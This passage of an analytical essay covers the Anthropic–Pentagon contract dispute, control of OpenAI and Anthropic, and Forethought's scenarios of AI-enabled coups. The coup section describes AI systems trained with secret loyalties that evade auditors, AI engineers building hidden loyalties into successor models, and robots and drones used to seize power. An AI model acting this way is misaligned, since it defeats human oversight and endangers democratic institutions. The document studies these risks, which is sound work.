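The judges reached different conclusions only partly because of the wording of the laws. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while Katsas asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. They also took different views of similar facts. In one incident in the California record, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed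 to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The government's general worry is reasonable, because a developer could train restrictions into a model that the customer's tests fail to find. But any developer could do this, and one that planned to sabotage its customer would have little reason to announce its limits in a contract. The government's best evidence is probably Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to an exclusion. No military would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone, although Anthropic may have intended the offer as a concession.

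On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on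 non-defence work.

### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. People who like Anthropic's two exclusions might also object to those another company chose. For example, a supplier with different politics could refuse to let the military help an ally that most voters want to defend.

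A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the exclusions would have had little practical effect on its work. The Pentagon could reply that it was defending a principle, because a supplier that can enforce two limits might later ask for many more.

Anthropic agrees that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions. It objects that limiting use to what is "lawful" offers too little protection when the law is out of date, as it arguably is on purchased phone locations. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence analyst has bought locations for a million phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended two protests and guess each person's political views. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether this was allowed, perhaps in an opinion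 that the public never sees. Officials may also ignore or hide legal advice, as they did for years in Australia over Robodebt. Under Anthropic's terms, the request would probably breach the contract even if the Pentagon's lawyers considered it lawful.

This is a more convincing use of "cultural lag" than most, because Amodei can name both the technical change and the rule it has made outdated. His argument supports changing the law, but it doesn't show that a company should write the new one. The Pentagon could be right that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, and Amodei could be right that their current rules are inadequate.

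EFF takes roughly this view. It thinks the government broke the law by punishing Anthropic, but it doesn't want a few powerful people in the military and at an AI company to use "closed-door contract negotiations" to decide how much privacy Americans have. It also warns that Anthropic and other companies might agree to help with some surveillance under the right conditions. A company can change its policy whenever its leaders, finances or competitors change, and the people under surveillance have no say.

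### The limits of a contract

Even if Anthropic had kept its exclusions, it would have found them very hard to enforce. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude records for each one, and the monitoring system can't block anything. Lin's order describes the exclusions as a "purely contractual limit". In the example of the two protests, Anthropic would learn of the breach only if somebody at the Pentagon leaked it or an official investigation made it public. If the Pentagon kept no record of the prompts and answers, even an investigator with full access might not be able to work out what the analyst had asked for.

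Even if Anthropic did find out, it could do little. It couldn't shut down a model that the Pentagon had already installed. It could sue, but much of the evidence would be classified. It could also refuse to supply the next version, but refusing led to the designation in the first place, and Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to cooperate. A developer could instead train the model itself to refuse, which doesn't depend on seeing the customer's prompts. But the Pentagon fears exactly this, and the wider purpose of a task might not be clear from the task itself, as in Barak's example of the tax audits.

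Competition weakens the contract further. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI's announcement soon confirmed it. An exclusion restrains the government only if every capable developer insists on a similar one, or if one developer's model is so much better that officials can't do without it. Claude's quality seems to have given Anthropic some leverage of this second kind. After the ban, the government kept discussing Mythos, Anthropic's next model, with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

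Anthropic feared that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that AI companies don't always do what is most profitable. But the company accepted most of the Pentagon's demands, and refusing two of them didn't stop the Pentagon from getting a capable model on other terms.

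The exclusions still led to a public argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic about AI surveillance, and added to the pressure on OpenAI to amend its own contract. The dispute also produced a detailed court record and attracted unusual allies. In the Washington case, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The only outside brief listed for the government came from Thayer. A limit in a contract can therefore alert the public, provided that the government asks the supplier to remove it instead of quietly ignoring it.

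Jordan Ryan proposes ways to make such limits easier to enforce. Independent experts with security clearances would check whether the safeguards in classified systems work. AI companies with government contracts would publish reports on which restrictions they had included and which they had waived. Ryan also wants legislation to protect civil liberties from uses of AI that current surveillance law didn't anticipate.

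Congress has done little about this so far. After the August ruling, EFF complained that Congress had "abdicated its responsibility" to adopt privacy safeguards. A House committee voted in May to restrict purchases of location data but left out the Pentagon. Congress could limit military surveillance through this year's defence bill, but some members hope to use the bill to renew Section 702 instead.

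## Commercial pressure and control inside AI companies

Anthropic kept its ban on mass surveillance because its leaders were willing to lose business over it. Other leaders, or the same ones under more financial pressure, might have given way. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to guard against this by giving power to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit. OpenAI has rewritten its arrangement several times as it raised more money. Anthropic's is newer and hasn't yet been through a serious dispute.

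### How OpenAI's structure changed

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders to please, but it also couldn't sell shares to raise the billions of dollars that its leaders soon decided they needed for computing.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. The nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive, and they had a duty to its mission rather than to investors.

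The board used that power on 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave the public few details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

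It is only partly fair to describe Altman's return to OpenAI, after the board fired him, as money defeating safety. The directors never publicly named a particular danger that he had created, and employees may have honestly thought the board was wrong. The episode does show that the legal right to fire a chief executive gives a board little power if nearly everyone else can quit. The employees had that leverage because OpenAI couldn't run without them. If AI takes over most of their work, it may become easier for a future board to remove a chief executive and for a future chief executive to ignore the staff.

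In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because state law lets them protect the assets of charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

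It completed the restructuring that October and abolished the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors have to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
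- A committee of the foundation's board can order safety measures, including halting the release of a model.
- The head of that committee can't be a director of the company.
- OpenAI has to give notice of significant changes to its governance.

This was a success for public officials, who used old charity law to change the plans of one of the world's most valuable companies without waiting for a new AI law. But the arrangement has two weaknesses. When it began, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation's wealth also consists mostly of OpenAI shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, so holding back a profitable model could cost the foundation a fortune.

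### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trust would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. The trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits.

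Directors chosen by the trust first became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to Anthropic, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors resigned the next month, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust still hadn't filled the seat by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so for several months the trust could have lost a vote on the board it was supposed to control.

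Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic disclosed a structure with five classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before listing, sets out who votes on what:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
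| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders' control of Anthropic depends little on how much of it they own. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. By his figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

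Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish a list of its contracts with intelligence agencies, and there are 1,000 votes in total. Even if every Class A share votes yes, four of the seven founders can defeat the proposal:

- Class A: 499 yes
- Class F: 501 no
- Result: the proposal fails by two votes

The public's votes matter only if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. In that case, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A voted 300 to 199 in favour, Class F would split about 301 to 200, and the proposal would pass by about 601 to 399.

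If the directors had to decide whether to delay a profitable model that may be dangerous, the four chosen by the trust could outvote the other three on a full board of seven, even if every founder objected. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But the trust can only do this through its directors, who may disagree with the trustees or with one another. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

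The founders might also be able to change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rule in the original design that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without its trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. So in a serious conflict between the founders and the trust, the employees, who would have a great deal of money at stake, could decide the outcome, much as they did at OpenAI.

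Such an override makes sense because trustees who choose their own successors could make terrible decisions, and nobody could remove them. But the trust is a much weaker check on the founders if they need only their employees' support to overrule it.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. The trust's power has no end date, so the trust would become the strongest force in the company. Its current chair runs a global health charity, and the other trustees are a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety.

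Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is much rarer, and gives outsiders a power that most founders would not accept. Still, the trust mostly protects Anthropic from its investors. It offers less protection against a bad decision by the founders, because they run the company, dominate shareholder votes and may be able to weaken the trust.

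### Three dismissals and the outside assessors

Boards and trustees can act only on problems they hear about, usually from staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts and quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings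 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company has to protect some information, such as unpublished security flaws, and a safety researcher can mishandle it like anyone else. But whoever is right, an employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less after watching three colleagues lose their jobs.

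Both companies have since given evaluators more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a specified area of work. The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

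This is much better than testing a finished model from outside, because an assessor inside the company can find out whether staff skipped a test or managers ignored a warning. The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, though, because they work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can reasonably redact technical secrets, but it has an obvious temptation to redact embarrassing facts too. Readers could judge this better if the assessors could at least say how much the company had removed and why.

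### Racing rivals

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic pledged not to train more powerful models unless it could show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to keep such commitments on its own while competitors moved ahead. OpenAI had already stated in its 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

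These decisions are some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens the limits companies set for themselves. Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing the same way. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

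Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could easily survive a delayed model. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing very fast to pay for what it has ordered.

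Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also made their funding conditional on its growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months at its safety team's request and missed a target as a result, it could lose funding as well as sales. That risk could influence the decision even if nobody at Google had an opinion about the model. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how strong the pressure is.

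### Government customers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI companies were losing money and wanted steady public contracts, often with the police or military, to reduce their risk. Such a company would find it hard to refuse those customers' requests.

The financial part of this argument is weaker now, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Its whole Pentagon agreement was worth only about a day's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it.

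It had much more to lose from the government's other powers. The dispute with the Pentagon showed that officials can threaten a supplier's sales to customers who have nothing to do with the original contract. The government also decides where companies may sell their models and what rules they have to follow. So a company that doesn't need government money may still be afraid to say no. This pressure is also hard to observe, because there is no lawsuit when a company quietly agrees to a request.

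### Spending on elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence the rules on AI. Leading the Future, a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws, which it thinks would slow American companies and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own political groups.

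That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much in a year. The donation is good evidence that AI companies don't all want the same thing. But voters might reasonably object to both sides, since a company that funds a campaign for regulation can favour rules that suit its own products.

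Some complaints about state laws are fair. Fifty different reporting rules would waste time, and a small company would struggle with them more than Anthropic or OpenAI would. But Congress hasn't passed a national law to replace the state laws, so blocking them now would leave the companies with few binding rules. Politicians have also seen what happened to Bores, and the threat of a well-funded opponent could discourage them from proposing a bill.

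### How concentrated the industry is

Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. A few companies also dominate chip manufacturing and cloud computing. The market for models is a little more open. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for selling businesses direct access to language models.

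These companies also depend on one another. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of the company, and Google also competes with it. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Broadcom, which supplies chips, will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes from Anthropic in place of rent. Such deals let a young company compete with much larger ones, but it may have to buy its computing from those same companies, which profit if it succeeds.

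### Does competition protect the public?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't cut off their access. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap stays small, no company can keep a large advantage for long, and a newspaper or an opposition party can use AI nearly as capable as the government's.

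This is a strong reply to the fear that one company will control everything, but it is less convincing on surveillance, because the police can download an open model too, with no developer to refuse them. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the leading companies haven't released. And a small organisation that downloads a model needs chips to run it, so a government with enough computing power could run millions of copies while a newspaper ran ten.

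More competition would also make some of the other problems worse. Anthropic's rivals stop it from dominating the market, but they also led it to drop its safety pledge. Rules that applied to every developer could reduce this conflict, because a company could then keep a limit without losing customers to competitors without one.

### Disclosure and the cost of accidents

Going public has made Anthropic much more transparent. On 7 October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret and urged Anthropic to publish it. Less than three weeks later it was public, one of 33 exhibits that included the founders' agreement and contracts with major suppliers. Companies that mislead investors in such documents risk lawsuits and penalties, which makes the documents more trustworthy than reports such as Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress.

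But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it requires companies to disclose what matters to them. A contract to help a security agency analyse personal data might be too small to require disclosure. Anthropic also warned new shareholders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Disclosure still helps, because shareholders can sell their shares and reporters and legislators can read the same documents, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a decision.

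Companies also have a financial reason to avoid accidents. In October 2023 a self-driving car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis the following year after spending more than $10 billion. An AI company that caused a comparable disaster could lose customers, face lawsuits and prompt much stricter laws.

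Cruise faced such severe consequences because everyone could see the injury and a regulator could take its cars off the road. With surveillance, the harm can come from a model working as the customer wanted, such as when an agency uses it to find the organisers of a protest. The people it identifies aren't customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. Profit gives companies a good reason to prevent failures that hurt or embarrass their customers, but a much weaker one to prevent those customers from abusing power.

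## How a small group could take power with AI

The worst way a president or company leader could abuse AI would be to seize control of a country. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. The paper assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army is known to have such robots, so the paper is more useful as a scenario than as a forecast. Readers can go through a coup step by step and ask whose cooperation each step would need.

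### How coups work without AI

Coup plotters have never needed most of the army. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and some important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody objects. A tenth of the army can beat the other nine-tenths this way, even if most soldiers preferred the old government, because none of them knows what the rest will do.

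Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elected leaders have more often gained power gradually by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters, as happened in Venezuela, but that also takes many willing people.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

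**AI workers could end up loyal to one leader** without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a country close to war buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow presidential orders. The developer trains them to obey both the president and the law, but in the rush nobody decides which comes first. This makes no difference until a president gives an illegal order. A better rule would be hard to write, because a robot that refused every order that might be illegal would be dangerous in a war. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may also all say the law is on their side.

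A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to advance one actor's interests. The system would work normally for the army or ministry that bought it until that actor needed its help. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to secretly do this to a leading company's model, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. Both obstacles could weaken if AI takes over building AI. An executive could tell each generation of models to train a secret loyalty into the next, without a human engineer seeing the instructions. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own models were weaker than the developer's or they couldn't examine the training data.

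**Exclusive access to the strongest AI.** Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a single developer could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Someone who controlled a small share of them could have better legal, political and military advice than all their opponents combined. Rising costs, or a government merger of the leading companies, could leave only one developer building the most advanced models. Its leaders could then restrict the best models to a few people, and could justify this by the risk that those models might also help terrorists.

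These dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI engineers obey every order can have them build secret loyalties into AI systems, and exclusive access to the best models makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find.

### A president's route

Forethought gives several short scenarios for a head of state. Put together, they go roughly like this:

1. A popular president installs AI throughout the government and has it put presidential orders first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials who might have leaked, stalled or refused lose their jobs.
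2. The president puts all advanced AI development under one agency, for reasons of national security. AI companies can no longer turn down government work, as Anthropic did, and the opposition loses access to equally good models.
3. AI systems monitor the president's opponents and prepare prosecutions against them. No human investigator has to agree that the cases are fair.
4. The president orders a secret cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. No human hacker has to carry out the attack, so there isn't one to confess.
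5. The president dissolves the legislature and sends robots to keep its members out. The soldiers who might have let them in are no longer there.
6. People go on strike, but AI does enough of their work that the government can ignore them.

The list of people AI replaces does not include judges or legislators, who could stop the president at either of the first two steps, while humans still hold most government jobs. In Forethought's version, the courts come under pressure and let the automation go ahead. So this route still depends on some human cooperation, but from a few hundred people early on instead of many thousands at the end. Those few hundred would also find it difficult to know what they were agreeing to, because automating a tax office looks much the same whether or not a coup follows.

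### A company leader's route

A chief executive has no army and no legal claim to govern, so an attempt to take power from inside an AI company would depend on secrecy. It would start with the executive replacing most of the company's engineers with AI. An automated workforce couldn't threaten to quit the way OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

The executive then orders the AI systems working as engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Human engineers could have refused, or found the change when they reviewed one another's code. The new models behave perfectly in the army's tests, and no outside evaluator has good enough AI to detect the loyalty. Defence companies use the models to design and control drones, so the drones are loyal to the executive too. When the executive gives the order, the drones surround the seat of government and the generals can't call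 them off.

In another of Forethought's scenarios, the company uses its AI to build a huge industry of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the robots start making weapons, so the company doesn't need to infiltrate the army. Today, raising a private army would take thousands of people and several years, and somebody would report it.

The company route is much less plausible than the president's. The secret would have to stay hidden through several generations of models, and an army that bought AI from two independent developers could use each to check the other. Singh's theory suggests a further problem, which is that few soldiers would expect their comrades to follow a software executive, though they might well expect them to follow a president. The executive would therefore need enough force to win outright, whereas a president could succeed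 with a tenth of the army.

### South Korea's martial law attempt

Both routes assume that people can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. South Korea was a good test of this on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. His decree banned political activity, including meetings of the National Assembly. He had already tried to create an emergency. An appeals court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response, and sentenced him to 23 years in prison for this on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

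The constitution let the National Assembly end martial law with 151 votes, a majority of its 300 members. Yoon sent soldiers and police to prevent the vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough lawmakers could gather (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers broke into the main building through a window at 12:24 a.m. and staff piled up furniture to block the corridors. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. At 1:02 a.m., all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. If the soldiers had removed 40 of them, the vote would have failed.

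Delays of a few minutes therefore mattered a great deal. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, lists many of the officials who caused them:

| Who | What they did | Could AI have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul | Refused the troops' helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose, which delayed them by about 40 minutes | Yes, with software that approves flights |
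| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command | Told troops not to cross the bridge to the parliament | Yes, if robots replaced the troops and their commander |
| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a field commander | Responded passively to orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens | Yes, in the same way |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Objected to the seizure of the election commission's servers | Yes, with an AI legal adviser trained to approve the president's orders |
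| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps | Reported that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal; the corps sent no troops | Yes, in the same way |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not help find the people Yoon wanted to arrest | Largely, since AI can search location data |
| Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief | Sent police to the parliament but did not arrest lawmakers | Partly, though arrests would also need robots |
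| Lawmakers, parliamentary staff and protesters | Climbed fences, blocked corridors and voted | No, but robots might have been more willing to use force on them |

Other officers limited the damage. The commander of an airborne brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said he judged an order to drag out lawmakers to be illegal and defied it (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that he halted his troops after field commanders told him, "We cannot proceed."

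The Constitutional Court concluded that the National Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. This is the best evidence so far that rulers need human helpers and that those helpers can stop them. The evidence from Robodebt and Xinjiang is much weaker, because officials there kept unjust systems running for years. The difference is probably that Yoon's order was sudden and plainly extraordinary, and officers who stalled for an hour could expect parliament to act, while an official who processes doubtful debts every day has no such moment to refuse.

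### How firm were the refusals?

Some of the officers involved have since faced prosecution, so they have a strong interest in describing their actions as resistance. One special prosecutor decided not to charge Colonel Cho, concluding that he had responded passively to his orders or in effect refused them. A second team charged him in August 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the team alleges that he told troops to take batons and move towards the parliament, and didn't promptly withdraw them when he received the order to remove lawmakers. Cho says he thought it was a surprise counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his troops back. His trial began in November.

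Kwak's record is mixed too. He had sent the soldiers to parliament, and in September a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for his part in the insurrection. Four other commanders received between 10 and 18 years (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)). According to Financial News (2025), the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had already decided not to carry out the arrests because he felt "this is not right". But his officers blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers never got in.

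An opposition lawmaker said that counterintelligence troops at the election commission wasted time by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store (The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024)). Other soldiers entered the commission, took phones from the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. So many people obeyed Yoon up to a point, but he failed because too few would carry out the last and most violent part of his plan.

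### What an automated force would have done

Whether AI would have refused Yoon's orders depends on how it was trained. Colonel Kim was following ordinary procedure when he turned the helicopters away, and software with a rule against unexplained flights would have done the same. It matters more whether Yoon could have overridden that software. AI trained to put the law first might have refused all his illegal orders at once, and would have been a better safeguard than the officers were, but AI trained to put the president first would have refused none of them.

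Yoon also couldn't know in advance which colonels would object, and they could object without agreeing on a plan. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so a president could test one copy in private to learn what the rest would do.

Even partial automation could have changed the result. The soldiers' passivity hurt Yoon because he needed them to act. If he had also had a few hundred robots to clear the chamber, the same passivity would have helped him, because nobody would have stopped the robots. Davidson makes the more general point on AXRP that a coup could succeed with 10% of forces secretly loyal to the plotter, as long as the other 90% do nothing in a crisis.

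### Slower routes to the same result

A small group could also gain control over many years, without an order as shocking as Yoon's. The simplest way is to become extremely rich. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which one company or country has the only AI able to do most jobs and outgrows everyone else. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world's income, a larger share than any company has now, and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its income would match the rest of the world's after about 20 years and reach 99% of the total after about 40.

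Such a company could pay for election campaigns, hire the best lawyers, and threaten to move its datacentres abroad if a government taxed it properly. But a government can still tax the company, break it up or seize its property as long as the police and courts do their jobs. The government would also have a couple of decades' warning. Wealth is most dangerous if the company uses it to change the law before anyone feels an urgent need to act.

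Governments might also stop needing their citizens' money. Healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, ministers would have more reason to please those companies. Governments that live off oil often become less accountable in a similar way, which political scientists call the "resource curse". But Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. Even in a country like that, workers would lose some of their power to strike, and voters would have to rely more on elections.

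Controlling what people know could make every other route to power easier. In one fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president wants to stop two AI companies from merging. Economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse and let China take the lead, but the models run on one of the companies' systems. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger and hear the same arguments, so the president gives up. The companies might not have planned this, since careless training could also bias an assistant towards its maker. Chinese chatbots already give politically slanted answers because the state requires them to. 80,000 Hours considers control of information the least studied route.

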